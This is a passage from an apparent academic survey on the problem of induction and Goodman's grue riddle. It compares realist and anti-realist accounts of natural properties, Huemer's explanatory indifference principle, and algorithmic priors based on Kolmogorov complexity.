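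Bradley also defends stopping where he does by borrowing a suggestion Dasgupta made in 2016, that facts about a thing's essence, or what it is to be that thing, don't call for explanation. If favouring uniformity in fundamental properties is part of what it is to be rational, then there may be nothing more to say about why rational people do it. But Dasgupta's suggestion was about what needs explaining, and it doesn't imply that rationality has this particular essence. It also doesn't protect Bradley from the later argument. Favouring uniformity in gratural properties may be part of the essence of being grational, which wouldn't need explaining either, and we would still have no reason to care more about being rational than about being grational.

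Sider compares this kind of answer to P. F. Strawson's 1952 answer to the problem of induction. Strawson held that induction is reasonable because being guided by past experience is part of what we mean by "reasonable". Many people find this unsatisfying, and Sider thinks the counter-inductivists help to show why. They could say, just as sincerely, that counter-induction is part of what *they* mean by "reasonable". If Strawson's point is all we can say for induction, we begin to look right only by our own definition. Sider notes that a Bayesian who builds a preference for inductive priors into the meaning of "rational" faces the same problem. He says it makes little difference whether one talks about the meaning of the word or the essence of the thing, because Dasgupta can produce a rival in either case.

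Sider develops a blunter reply from remarks by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. Suppose a realist says that scientists should aim for laws, and a critic answers that there is another relation, "shmould", such that scientists shmould aim for grue-like laws. The realist can reply that this changes the subject, because the question was what scientists *should* do. Sider thinks that anyone who resists Dasgupta will eventually have to say something like this. But he thinks it is too early to say it here, because the existence of "shmould" does seem to threaten the objectivity of the original claim. If we could just as well have used "should" to mean shmould, then the truth of "scientists should aim for laws" looks like the result of an arbitrary choice.

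### Sider on what makes a claim objective

Sider's own reply therefore begins with objectivity. He shows that a claim can fail to be objective even if it would be true whatever anyone said or believed, using an example from the philosopher Karen Bennett. Some bars serve a sour apple drink in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini, to the disgust of purists. Suppose linguists established that "martini", as people actually use it, means any alcoholic drink in a glass of that shape. Then the apple drink is a martini, and it would still have been one if we had all talked like purists, just as cats would still have had four legs if we had used the word "cat" for ostriches. But surely it isn't an objective matter whether the drink is a martini, because we could so easily have drawn the line somewhere else.

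Sider proposes that a sentence fails to be objective if its truth value would be different had one of its words had another meaning that satisfies two conditions. First, the other meaning must be a *candidate*, which means that people who used the word that way would still be using it to do the same job. The purist's definition of "martini" is a candidate meaning for that word, but the meaning of "cow" is not. Second, the other meaning must be as natural as the actual one.

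The naturalness requirement is meant to handle cases like this one. Suppose Mars contains a single atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" stand for all lithium except that atom. A community that used "lithium" to mean lithium-minus would talk almost exactly as we do, so lithium-minus is a candidate meaning for "lithium". On that meaning, "there is lithium on Mars" is false. Yet whether there is lithium on Mars is as objective as anything could be. Sider says lithium-minus doesn't threaten this objectivity because it is much less natural than lithium.

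He then applies the account to the claim that scientists ought to aim for laws, by which he means simple generalisations about natural properties. He assumes that a correct account of this "ought" would mention some natural properties, N, and have the form φ(x, p, N), a relation between a scientist x and a proposition p. Dasgupta's rival relation, φ(x, p, N′), replaces N with grue-like counterparts. The sentence "scientists ought to aim for laws" is false if "ought" means the rival relation. But the properties in N′ are much less natural than those in N, which makes the rival relation less natural too. So the claim about laws remains objective, just as the claim about Mars does.

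Sider offers only a sketch of a theory of this "ought". We ought to aim for laws because our world has many, and in such a world the aim tends to succeed. In a footnote he extends this to priors, suggesting that rational ones would favour simple and informative systems of generalisations, with natural properties helping to determine what counts as simple. These priors would be rational partly because of a fact about the actual world, perhaps that many such systems are true in it, or that their truth helped shape the inductive habits we evolved. The rest of the explanation would be a fact about us, such as that evolution could build these habits into creatures like us.

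This would support much the same priors as Bradley's principle, but for reasons Bradley could not accept. Bradley ranks possible worlds the same way whichever of them is actual, whereas on Sider's sketch, whether a prior is rational depends partly on which world is actual. Two people could apparently have the same prior and the same experiences so far, but only the one living in an orderly world would be rational, and neither could tell whether she was that one.

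A more obvious worry is that Sider uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness. He expects Dasgupta to say that people who project grue have their own notion of objectivity, *shmobjectivity*, which excludes meanings for being insufficiently gratural. By that standard, their claims are secure and ours are not. Sider answers that our notions are natural and theirs aren't, and that this is the only asymmetry a realist needs. He admits that this answer won't persuade Dasgupta, or even someone undecided. He compares it to arguing with a sceptic about the external world, where remaining unconvinced by the sceptic is much easier than converting them. He thinks a realist needs only "an outlook that is plausible by realist lights".

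This is a fair defence of someone who is already a realist, and Sider also has a good point against Dasgupta. "Electron" could have meant flying pig, so if every possible change of meaning counted against objectivity, not even "there are electrons" would be objective. Dasgupta therefore needs some restriction on which meanings count, and Sider at least offers one. But Sider isn't trying to persuade the undecided, and they include anyone who doesn't yet know whether her priors should favour fundamental properties.

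Sider also concedes that "rational" may have an equally natural candidate meaning on which any prior that obeys the probability rules is allowed. It would then not be objective that scientists should look for laws, though it could still be objective that *if* there are any further constraints on belief, they favour natural properties. Sider isn't sure that this would conflict with realism. The concession matters more to Bradley, who wants to solve the problem of induction. The conditional wouldn't solve it, because a reasoner who accepted no further constraints could keep a flat prior and never learn anything about emeralds.

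### Andrews on unexplained value

Andrews thinks Sider's defensive stance leads to a stalemate in which only people who are already realists have a reason to be. He offers one reply on the realist's terms and another on the anti-realist's.

Realists can reply by rejecting the third premise, which Andrews calls *explanatory normativity*, the claim that if a property ought to feature in our theories, there must be an explanation of why. He suggests that realists instead accept *primitive normativity*, on which no explanation is needed. Natural properties would then have intrinsic value, meaning that they are valuable in themselves and not because of what they lead to. A critic might accept that some values have no explanation and still ask why this should be one of them. Andrews answers that if the value of natural properties is inherent in them, nothing outside them could explain it.

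Someone who projects grue can say all of this about gratural properties, and Andrews's realist has no argument against her. Andrews allows that realists could be wrong about which properties are natural, and he leaves aside how scientists would identify the valuable ones. So even if the proposal makes realism consistent, it doesn't help anyone choose between a green prior and a grue one.

Andrews's other reply is that the anti-realist faces Dasgupta's demand too. If some properties belong in our theories because we prefer them, she must explain why our preferences matter. If naming a property "natural" doesn't make it valuable, then neither does pointing out that someone prefers it. The anti-realist might say that our preferences matter because they explain why certain properties have value. Andrews then asks why it should matter whether a value has an explanation. At some point, he argues,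 the anti-realist will have to accept a value that nothing explains, and then she can't object when realists do the same.

It isn't clear that Dasgupta has as much to explain as the realist does. Someone who says that asparagus is tasty, and means only that it is tasty to her, doesn't have to show that her palate has authority over other people's. Similarly, Dasgupta can allow that the preferences of people who like grue support grue in whatever way ours support green. He makes no claim about what everyone ought to prefer, which was the claim that seemed to need a special explanation. Andrews has a better case against the view that Sider attributes to Dasgupta, on which our interests are the reason we really ought to theorise with natural properties. It is fair to ask what gives that "ought" its force. But if Andrews is right, he has shown only that both sides need unexplained values, not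 that any of those values favour green.

### Properties that figure in laws

Realists might do better to give up some objectivity. In *Naturalness by Law*, Gómez Sánchez says that Dasgupta's arguments threaten only the idea that a distinction between properties could matter by its nature alone, whatever we were like. She isn't sure that Lewis and Sider need that idea, and she is fairly certain that she doesn't. She expects the importance of naturalness to depend partly on facts about us, such as that we are agents, have goals, value truth, and are limited in what we can find out. She accepts that this may make naturalness "parochial". She thinks that would be a problem only if it undermined plausible principles about induction or explanation, and she isn't convinced that it does.

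A lot depends on which facts about us are relevant. People who project grue also act, pursue goals and have limited memories. If such general facts are enough to favour green, they favour it for everyone, and we can tell the grue projectors that they are mistaken by their own standards. If the relevant facts are narrower, such as our habit of using the word "green", we have returned to Goodman's view. The facts Gómez Sánchez lists are general, which makes her suggestion more attractive than a simple appeal to preference. She doesn't explain how they favour green, though, and the obvious link is truth. Dasgupta would probably dispute that link as well. In the 2025 chapter he claims that there are countless truth-like properties of judgements, one for every set of judgements, so the grue projectors might value one of those instead.

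Her own theory is that a natural property is one that appears in a law of nature. She uses "law" broadly, so that "spinach is iron-rich" could be a law, because it captures a pattern we can rely on to predict and explain things. On this theory green, kangaroos and pain can all be natural without being fundamental. This fits ordinary inductions better than Lewis's theory, which measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in fundamental terms. Suppose pain takes many physical forms and its definition is a long list of them. Deleting a few items makes the definition shorter, so by Lewis's measure the resulting property is more natural than pain, even though nobody would want to project it.

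If Gómez Sánchez is right, rational priors may have to favour uniformity in the properties that figure in laws, many of which are not fundamental. A reasoner without evidence doesn't know the actual laws, but she could, as Bradley suggests, work out the laws of each possible world from its full description. However, a world in which all emeralds are grue may have a law about grue, and then Goodman's riddle comes back. Gómez Sánchez may be able to avoid this, because her account of laws also uses chains of definitions that lead back to fundamental properties, and a definition of grue is likely to be more complicated than one of green. That would give fundamental properties an indirect role in choosing a prior. Dasgupta could then ask why simplicity in fundamental terms should count.

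### Objectivity and primitive normativity

Andrews leaves the value of naturalness unexplained, and Gómez Sánchez lets it depend partly on us. Dasgupta's 2025 chapter implies that realists must take one of these two positions, and that only the first would give them the objectivity they want.

Dasgupta begins by separating the realist's metaphysical claim that certain properties are natural from the further claim that it is right to think in terms of them. Without the second claim, he argues, the first has no implications for how we should think. Some realists hold that green corresponds to a universal, a real entity that all green things share, while grue doesn't. Dasgupta compares this universal to an appendage attached to the property of being green. It may well exist, but he asks why an appendage should make it right to think in terms of green.

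So realists need the second claim to hold independently of us. Suppose it were right to use natural concepts only because our lives go better when we do. We can imagine a community, which Dasgupta calls the Gruesters, whose lives go better when they use gratural concepts. Natural concepts would then be right for us and wrong for them, and the world itself would favour neither set of concepts.

Suppose instead that natural concepts are right whatever anyone's life is like. The Gruesters may then have a concept, "gright", that likewise applies to gratural concepts whatever anyone's life is like. Nothing so far makes it better for concepts to be right, as ours are, than gright, as theirs are. Dasgupta says that breaking this symmetry would require a further fact, which he calls *normative significance*, that makes naturalness matter more than graturalness.

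Dasgupta argues that normative significance can't consist in anything else. Suppose naturalness is normatively significant because it has some property N. Since properties are abundant, there is another property, G, that is related to graturalness as N is to naturalness. N would then have to matter more than G, and we would have to ask what makes that true. Something must matter without anything further making it matter. (Even an infinite chain of reasons would never reach a purely factual starting point.) The realist is therefore committed to primitive normativity. Dasgupta adds that once she accepts it, the metaphysics is unnecessary, because she could say directly that green is normatively significant and leave out naturalness and universals.

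Andrews and Dasgupta could almost agree up to this point. Both think that the value of natural properties must be primitive if it is objective. But Andrews recommends that realists accept primitive normativity, while Dasgupta, for reasons he gives elsewhere, doesn't believe there is any. He concludes that nothing is objective in the realists' sense, not even the boundary between ourselves and the world, because if nature has no joints, that boundary is only a line we happen to draw.

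The same choice applies to Bradley's principle. If it is an objective constraint that nothing explains, it is a case of primitive normativity, and anyone who shares Dasgupta's doubts will reject it. Sider would resist the argument at an earlier step. The chapter doesn't discuss his reply, but he would presumably say that "right" is a more natural concept than "gright", which already breaks the symmetry. To Dasgupta, this greater naturalness is just another appendage. They disagree about whether a difference in naturalness can by itself make one standard better than another, and neither has an argument on this point that the other would have to accept.

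If Dasgupta's argument works, it applies to much more than a preference for green. People might conditionalise until 2050, follow some other rule afterwards, and call this "grational". We can ask what makes it better to be rational than grational in this sense too, and by Dasgupta's reasoning only primitive normativity could make it better. This might help Bradley, since a principle about fundamental properties would be no worse off than the rule for learning that all Bayesians use.

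One difference, however, is that Bayesians have a separate argument for conditionalisation. If someone plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her a series of bets that she will consider fair but that together guarantee her a loss. No bookmaker can do this to someone merely because she projects grue, since her probabilities are coherent and she can update them by conditionalisation. She will lose her bets on blue emeralds only if the emeralds turn out to be green.

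## An artificial brain: equal probabilities at the basic level

A reasoner who could answer Dasgupta would still have to turn a preference for fundamental properties into numbers. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) proposes a rule that might help. Under this rule, when the evidence favours no possibility over another, she should give equal probabilities to the possibilities at the most explanatorily basic level, which explains the rest, and work out all other probabilities from those.

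### Dividing the possibilities

Huemer's rule is meant to repair the *principle of indifference*, which tells a reasoner to give two possibilities the same probability if she has no more reason to believe one than the other. The probabilities she ends up with depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose a stranger has a playing card in his pocket. If she treats all 52 cards as equally probable, the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. But she could also divide the cards into threes, fours and everything else, then divide the fours into clubs and others. Applying the principle at each step would give her 1/6.

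Most people would dismiss the second division as silly, but sometimes neither division is silly. In one of Huemer's examples, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If we spread probability evenly over durations, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But a trip that short requires an average speed above about 67 miles per hour, and two thirds of the possible speeds are above that, so if we spread probability evenly over speeds, the probability is 2/3. The two emeralds raise the same problem, because we can treat either the colour sequences or the colour frequencies as equally probable.

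Huemer illustrates his rule with an artificial brain. Scientists have built a conscious brain and put it into one of the 4 million physical states that brain science recognises. The brain is artificial so that we can't rely on what we know about ordinary brains. Of these states, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. If we treat painful, pleasant and neutral as equally likely, the probability that the brain is in pain is 1/3. If we instead treat the physical states as equally likely, the probability is 100,000 divided by 4 million, or 0.025. Huemer thinks 0.025 is clearly right, because the brain's physical state determines how it feels and not the other way round.

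This example also counts against Carnap's idea that priors should follow the thinker's basic concepts. We form the concept of pain directly from experience, whereas we would need complicated theories to describe the 4 million brain states. Huemer points out that this difference doesn't affect the answer. The example is a cleaner test than the jade example because Huemer stipulates what the reasoner knows.

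However, the list of brain states is also much longer than the list of feelings, so perhaps we just prefer the most detailed list, as we do with the playing cards. Climenhaga's *The structure of epistemic probabilities* (2019) defends a more general version of Huemer's rule and describes a case that separates the two explanations. An urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and someone will draw twice without putting the first ball back. If the first ball is white, he will add a green ball before drawing again. There are three complete outcomes: black then white, white then black, and white then green. If they are equally probable, the first ball has a 2/3 chance of being white. That can't be right, since the urn holds one ball of each colour when the first is drawn. We get the sensible answer, 1/2, by giving the two possible first draws equal probability and then dividing each one's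 probability among the second draws that could follow it.

Choosing which level to treat as basic is harder. Brain states consist of arrangements of particles, which in turn explain them. Suppose particles could form each painful state in 39 ways and every other state in only one. There would then be 3.9 million painful arrangements and 3.9 million others, and giving each arrangement equal probability would raise the probability of pain from 0.025 to 1/2. Huemer says that a reasoner should use the most basic level she knows about and, if she later discovers a deeper one, change her probabilities to what they would have been had she known about it all along. He accepts that this change is not conditionalisation, so on his view a prior does not settle in advance how she will respond to everything she learns. Bradley avoids this by starting from fully described worlds.

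### From laws to emeralds

Suppose laws of nature govern events, and a law explains why emeralds have the colours they do. Under Huemer's rule, we should then give equal probabilities to the possible laws rather than to the possible colour sequences. Bradley's example has three possible laws: emeralds are always green, each emerald has a 50% chance of being green and is otherwise blue, or emeralds are always blue.

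| Law | Probability at first | Probability after one green emerald | Chance it gives of a second green emerald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Half chance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always blue | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

A green emerald rules out "always blue". It also makes "always green" twice as probable as "half chance", because a green emerald was certain under the first law and had an even chance under the second. The probability that the next emerald is green is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 5/6.

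Bradley's own figure is 2/3 because he simplifies. He splits the 1/3 probability of "half chance" between green-blue and blue-green, as if a 50% chance guaranteed one stone of each colour. But two such stones match half the time, so each of the four sequences should get a quarter of that third, or 1/12. This raises the probability of two green stones from 1/3 to 1/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. Bradley acknowledges in a footnote that a full calculation would favour uniform sequences more strongly.

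Huemer starts with a longer list of laws, one for every possible chance of green from 0 to 1, and spreads probability evenly over them. For two emeralds, this gives exactly Bradley's simplified figures, which are also what you get from the prior that puts equal weight on each colour frequency. Huemer thus has a reason to prefer this prior to the flat one, because chances explain sequences.

But a chance of exactly 1 is only one of infinitely many possible chances, so the law that all emeralds must be green starts with probability 0, and conditionalisation can never raise a probability from 0. Huemer thinks that enough green emeralds should be able to confirm such a law. He therefore considers giving probability 1/4 to this law and 1/4 to the law that all emeralds must be blue, and spreading the remaining 1/2 evenly over the possible chances. After 97 green emeralds, the law that all emeralds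 must be green is then 98% probable.

This prior also makes a second green emerald 5/6 probable after we have seen only one, which Huemer calls "scarcely believable". The same objection applies to the calculation with three laws, because someone who has seen a single outcome of an unknown process has little reason to be 83% sure of the next. Huemer suggests adding a third possibility, that no law governs the process, which may mean that each outcome has an even chance. If each of the three possibilities gets a probability of 1/3, the probability of a second green emerald falls to 13/18, or about 72%. So even after we agree to start with laws, the answer depends on how we classify them.

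### If laws only summarise events

On a *Humean* view, named after David Hume, laws are nothing more than patterns in what happens. Lewis held such a view, and took the laws to be part of the description of the world that best combines simplicity with information. On this view, the colours of individual emeralds are more basic than the law and explain it, as the parts of a thing explain the whole. Under Huemer's rule, we must then give every colour sequence the same probability, which brings back the flat prior and makes learning impossible. Huemer takes this as a reason to believe in laws that govern what happens.

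Bradley considers this the best argument for such laws, but doesn't think it forces anyone to accept them. A Humean can reject Huemer's rule and give higher priors to worlds that have short descriptions in terms of fundamental properties. The all-green sequence is then more probable than a mixed one, whether or not laws govern anything. So the argument shows only that Humeans can't combine their view of laws with equal probabilities at the basic level.

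A reasoner can also learn without first settling this dispute. Smithson says in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that Huemer would give probability 1/3 each to deterministic laws, laws that set chances and the Humean view. Smithson objects that we could just as well start by dividing governing laws from Humean ones, which would raise the probability of the Humean view to 1/2. He sees no principled way to choose between these divisions.

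Either way she can learn something. If she gives 1/2 to the Humean view, with its flat prior, and 1/2 to Bradley's three governing laws, seeing one green emerald raises the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 2/3. The drawback is that emeralds become evidence about metaphysics. Ten green stones in a row are about 342 times as probable on the three governing laws as on the flat prior, so she would end up almost certain that laws govern. A Humean will object that both sides accept the same facts about emeralds, and that looking at more stones can't settle what a law is.

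Believing in governing laws doesn't help much unless the reasoner assigns probabilities to the laws first. Builes illustrates this with a calculation in *The Ineffability of Induction*. He imagines that every possible world is a grid of black and white squares with ten rows and ten columns, where the columns are successive times. The first five columns are identical. If all grids are equally probable, the chance that the last five columns will match them is 1 in 2 to the power of 50. Suppose that each grid with ten identical columns also has a twin that looks the same but has a law enforcing the pattern. If all these worlds are equally probable, the chance roughly doubles but remains negligible.

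There is another reason not to give every complete world the same probability. Suppose a law gives each emerald a 90% chance of being green. Two green stones then have a chance of 81% and two blue stones a chance of 1%. But if every combination of a law and a colour sequence has the same probability, we must consider the two outcomes equally likely under that law. In *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, Gallow proves more generally that people who believe in governing chances can't both trust those chances and consider all complete worlds equally likely.

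Huemer is indifferent about the laws and trusts the chances they set. Gallow knows of no good reason to stop there. Some philosophers defend indifference as a form of caution, but a cautious person would also avoid assuming that chances are a good guide to events. If we may assume that without evidence, it is unclear why we may not simply assume that nature is uniform. Climenhaga could answer that an explanation directly fixes how probable its effects are. If we know that an urn holds one black ball and two white ones, we can see that the probability of drawing black is 1/3 without comparing complete worlds. This explains why we should trust chances if we accept that chances explain events, which a Humean denies.

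### Laws that change

All of Huemer's laws so far give emeralds the same chance of being green at every time. Smithson asks why someone who doubts induction should accept this restriction. Suppose we add two laws to Bradley's three. One makes the first emerald green and the second blue, and the other does the reverse. Each of the five laws gets 1/5. The first emerald still has a 1/2 chance of being green, but the probability that both are green is now 1/5 from "always green" plus 1/20 from "half chance", or 1/4. Dividing 1/4 by 1/2 gives 1/2, so once again, seeing a green emerald doesn't change the probability that the next one is green.

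Smithson reports Huemer's reply that a long run of green emeralds will eventually convince us that the chance is stable, however low a probability we give this at the start, provided it is above 0. The reply assumes that if the chance is unstable, each emerald is like the toss of a fair coin, which makes a long green run very improbable. If we start out thinking stability is only 0.1% likely, 20 green emeralds make the next one about 95% likely to be green.

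Smithson answers that no sensible sceptic would accept that assumption. Sceptics agree that the past has been regular, and doubt only that the future will be. They can propose a law on which the chance that an emerald is green stays constant until the observations end and then drops to zero. This law fits the past as well as a law on which the chance never changes. If the two laws start out equally probable, the probability that the next emerald is green approaches 1/2 as the run of green emeralds gets longer.

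But Smithson's law has to switch exactly when the observations stop, and a reasoner who chooses her prior in advance can't give a high probability to every possible switching point. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to a hundred emeralds all being green and divides the other 1/2 equally among 99 laws on which the sequence switches from green to blue after the first stone, the second, and so on. As long as she sees only green emeralds, she will be at least 99% confident that the next is green. If she instead gives all 100 laws equal probability, her confidence falls from 99% after the first green emerald to 50% after the ninety-ninth.

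The result therefore depends on whether she may first divide stable laws from changing ones. Smithson compares this to giving "the three of clubs" the same probability as the other 51 cards combined. If we instead give equal probability to every way a chance could vary over time, the next chance is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it, whatever has happened so far, and we learn nothing. Huemer could say that a stable law differs in kind from a changing one, whereas the three of clubs is just another card. Smithson considers this reply and says that its defender still has to explain why the difference should matter. The obvious explanation is that stable laws are simpler, but then the probabilities would be justified by simplicity rather than by indifference, as was intended.

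### Whether "basic" means fundamental

Bradley argues that Huemer's rule tacitly depends on fundamentality. In the brain example, we explain a feeling by the physical state that gives rise to it, and such explanations lead towards more fundamental properties. Bradley is right about that example, but Huemer also counts causes and earlier events as explanatorily basic. In another of Huemer's cases, someone draws a red, blue or green marble and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Huemer gives the three colours equal probabilities, so the lamp has a 1/3 chance of being on. The colour of a marble is no more fundamental than the state of a lamp, and is explanatorily prior here only because the draw determines what the person does with the lamp.

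The two ideas may give different answers. Huemer gives a probability of 2/3 that Sue took less than an hour and a half, because her speed causes the trip's duration. But her average speed is just the distance divided by the time, so someone who cares about fundamentality might prefer to treat durations as equally likely and answer 1/2.

However, Huemer does need something like fundamentality to deal with grue. He says he is considering only inductions with ordinary predicates, so he doesn't claim to solve Goodman's riddle. If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances that an emerald is *grue*, his calculation produces the grue prior instead. He could answer that colour is more basic, because whether a stone is grue depends on its colour and on when someone observes it. But Goodman showed that a grue speaker can make the reverse claim. To break the tie, Huemer would have to say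 that green really is the more fundamental property. The grue speaker can also reverse the distinction between stable and changing laws, since a law that makes all emeralds green makes them change from grue to bleen.

Builes faces a similar problem. He wants to give some probability to the hypothesis that only regular worlds are possible, and he considers a rival hypothesis that grids must be regular for five columns but can have any pattern after that. He replies that no philosopher has defended such a view, and that what is necessary can't be so arbitrary. But he admits he is assuming an objective difference between green and grue.

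Bradley makes this assumption openly, and says that fundamental properties serve partly to exclude laws such as "all emeralds are grue" from the list. But other laws can make the same predictions without mentioning grue. "The first emerald is green and the second is blue" mentions only colours and an order. Including this law and its reverse, "the first emerald is blue and the second is green", was enough to bring the probability of a second green emerald back to 1/2. Since Bradley treats both colours as fundamental here, he can object only that this law takes longer to state than "all emeralds are green".

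## Twenty green emeralds: simplicity and the choice of language

Suppose a reasoner has seen twenty green emeralds and is considering two hypotheses. The first, "green throughout", is that every emerald is green. The second, "green, then blue", is that the first twenty are green and all later ones are blue. Both hypotheses imply that the first twenty would be green, so conditionalisation doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If she now thinks "green throughout" is a million times as probable as "green, then blue", she already thought so before she saw any emeralds.

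The hypothesis "green, then blue" doesn't mention grue, so the obvious objection is that it is more complicated. To base a prior on that objection, she needs a measure of complexity, and the best-known measure depends on the language she uses to describe the emeralds.

### Counting characters

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, in a given programming language. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, illustrates it with sequences that fit the two hypotheses if we write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. In a language much like C, the shortest program for an endless run of zeros might be this one, which has 19 characters:

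`repeat{output("0")}`

The shortest program for twenty zeros followed by endless ones might be this one, which has 55:

`i=1;repeat{if(i<21){output("0")}else{output("1")};i++;}`

The second program is longer because it has to keep count and change its output after the twentieth emerald.

These lengths become probabilities if we suppose that someone types at random on a keyboard with 64 symbols, one of which ends the program. Each extra character makes a particular program 64 times less likely. The program for "green, then blue" is 36 characters longer than the other, so it is 64 to the power of 36, or about 10 to the power of 65, times less likely. Philosophers call a prior of this kind *algorithmic*. The symbols are random, much as the colours are under a flat prior, but regular sequences are now more likely than irregular ones because short programs can produce them.

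Avni discusses three difficulties with basing priors on Kolmogorov complexity. One is that no program can calculate it for every sequence, because we can't always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever produce the right output. But Bayesians already assume that ideal reasoners know all the truths of first-order logic, and no program can identify all of those either. Another difficulty is that some processes in the world may be impossible for any program to reproduce. The standard response is to give them a probability of 0.

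The most serious difficulty is choosing the programming language. Suppose we add a command, `twentyzeros()`, that outputs twenty zeros followed by ones. That command is then the whole program for "green, then blue". It has 13 characters, while "green throughout" still needs 19. This reverses the ranking, and on the 64-symbol keyboard "green, then blue" becomes about 69 billion times as probable as "green throughout". Real programming languages leave out such a command because programmers would hardly ever use it, but that is no evidence about the colour of emeralds.

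Mathematicians have a partial answer, the *invariance theorem*. Let A and B be any two languages in which it is possible to write every program. Then there is a constant c, which depends on A and B but not on the sequence s, such that for every s

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and runs programs written in B. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for s is an A program for s, so c need be no larger than the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped, so changing the language can't change the complexity of any sequence by more than a fixed amount.

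But that fixed amount can be larger than the difference in complexity between our two hypotheses. Adding `twentyzeros()` reduced the complexity of one sequence from 55 characters to 13, so the fixed amount for these two languages is at least 42. The two hypotheses differ by only 36 characters in one language and 6 in the other. The theorem is useful for sequences so complicated that 42 characters hardly matter. Neither of our hypotheses becomes that complicated, because the same short programs work however many emeralds there are.

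More evidence does help. A green twenty-first emerald refutes "green, then blue" in every language, and no language can have a short command for every possible switching point. If the emeralds stay green, people with different algorithmic priors will all come to expect green. But however many emeralds someone has seen, some language makes a change right after the last one the simplest continuation. The theorem gives her no reason to think that her own language isn't like that.

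*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes a more general trick, which is to define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all of a theory's assumptions hold. The whole theory then becomes "Ξ = 0", so any theory, however messy, can be made as short as any other.

### Describing worlds in fundamental terms

Lewis faced a similar trick, because on his account simplicity helps determine what the laws of nature are. Someone could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in the worlds where a given system is true and to nothing anywhere else. The system would then need only one axiom, "everything is F". Lewis therefore compared systems only when their basic predicates refer to perfectly natural properties.

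Bradley offers this as one way to derive priors from fundamental properties. We describe each possible world using only predicates for fundamental properties, which makes the description *eligible*. We then give higher priors to worlds with simpler eligible descriptions. He tests the idea on two sentences of the same form:

- All emeralds are grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen.
- All emeralds are green if observed before t, and otherwise blue.

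If t is also the time in the definition of grue, the first sentence is true in a world where every emerald is green. If green and blue again count as fundamental, the eligible description of that world is "all emeralds are green". The second sentence is already eligible and gets no shorter. The all-green world therefore has the simpler description and the higher prior.

This deals with grue and with Ξ, but not with `twentyzeros()`. The command stands for a sequence of ordinary greens and blues, and a list of fundamental properties doesn't determine which commands to treat as basic. Avni points out that Bradley in effect just asserts that the all-green description is simpler, but grants for the sake of argument that he has a good measure of simplicity. A realist could try to extend the list, for example to logical notions such as "there is", which Sider has argued can be fundamental too. `twentyzeros()`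 might then be ineligible because it doesn't match any fundamental notion. But a reasoner would have to identify the fundamental logical vocabulary, as well as the fundamental properties, before she had any evidence.

### Recording only which experiences match

Avni argues that anyone with a good measure of simplicity can do without fundamental properties. On this proposal, a reasoner numbers her experiences in order, starting with 0. If she can't distinguish a new experience from an earlier one, she gives it the same number. Otherwise she gives it the next unused number. Roughly, two experiences are indistinguishable if swapping them would never change how things seemed to her. Seeing only green emeralds produces a row of 0s, while seeing twenty green ones and then blue ones produces twenty 0s followed by 1s. Simpler patterns get higher priors, so after twenty green emeralds she should expect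 more green.

Grue causes no trouble here because the pattern includes no descriptions. A green emerald looks the same whether the observer calls it green or grue. The method resembles Carnap's use of sensory concepts, but the reasoner doesn't have to know in advance which senses she has. If she has reason to think she has grown infrared receptors, she keeps her prior and treats this as evidence that a new kind of experience is coming. This is a good answer to one of Bradley's complaints about Carnap.

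The method still makes predictions depend on the observer. Avni imagines Martians who can't see colours but hear a beep when they encounter something grue and silence when they encounter something bleen. After twenty beeps, a Martian should expect more beeps, which means expecting emeralds that are in fact blue. A human should expect green ones. Avni finds the Martian's inference perfectly reasonable, and taken alone it is. But the human and the Martian have examined the same twenty stones, and their predictions about the next one differ only because their sense organs do. Bradley found the same kind of dependence implausible in Carnap.

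Avni also describes a Venusian with both senses, who has seen green and heard a beep twenty times. She should expect green and a beep again. She will be wrong, because the emeralds on Venus are stipulated to be grue, but Avni replies that a justified inference can have a false conclusion. The case is harder if the Venusian learns that the beeps track grue. She can then rule out green with a beep, and has to choose between blue with a beep and green with silence. The numbers represent only whether whole experiences match, so partial matches don't count and each option is simply a new experience. Both futures therefore have the same pattern, twenty 0s followed by 1s, and the method gives her no reason to prefer either.

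That is a serious limitation, because whole experiences hardly ever match. Avni concedes that most people have perhaps never had two indistinguishable experiences. Each of their experiences gets a new number, which supports only the prediction that the next one will be new too. Nobody could infer from such a pattern that the sun will rise tomorrow. Avni sets this aside as a problem for any theory of ideal reasoning, and notes that no human could carry out Bradley's method either. But Bradley's reasoner needs more computing power than people have, whereas extra computing power wouldn't help Avni's reasoner, because the numbers contain no information about how one sunrise resembles another.

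### Things nobody experiences

Avni's main argument compares what the two methods assume. Both need a measure of simplicity, and both rest on a principle that has no further explanation. Bradley's also requires that fundamental properties exist and that reasoners can identify them without evidence. If there is no good measure of simplicity, both methods fail, and if there is one, Avni's method needs fewer assumptions. In either case, Avni concludes, Bradley's method isn't the best available.

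This conclusion follows only if the two methods rank the same kind of hypothesis, and they don't. Avni's method ranks hypotheses about the reasoner's own sequence of experiences, while Bradley's applies to descriptions of whole worlds. If two worlds would give the reasoner exactly the same experiences but differ in the colour of the emeralds that nobody ever digs up, only Bradley's method can rank one above the other.

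Instruments cause a similar problem. Suppose a physicist measures the charge of twenty particles on a dial with a needle, then switches to a digital display. If all the particles have the same charge, nothing relevant has changed, but her experience is new and gets a new number. If the needle had been stuck, her experiences could have matched while the charges varied. Bradley's method is to look for uniformity in the charge itself, which is what she wants to know about.

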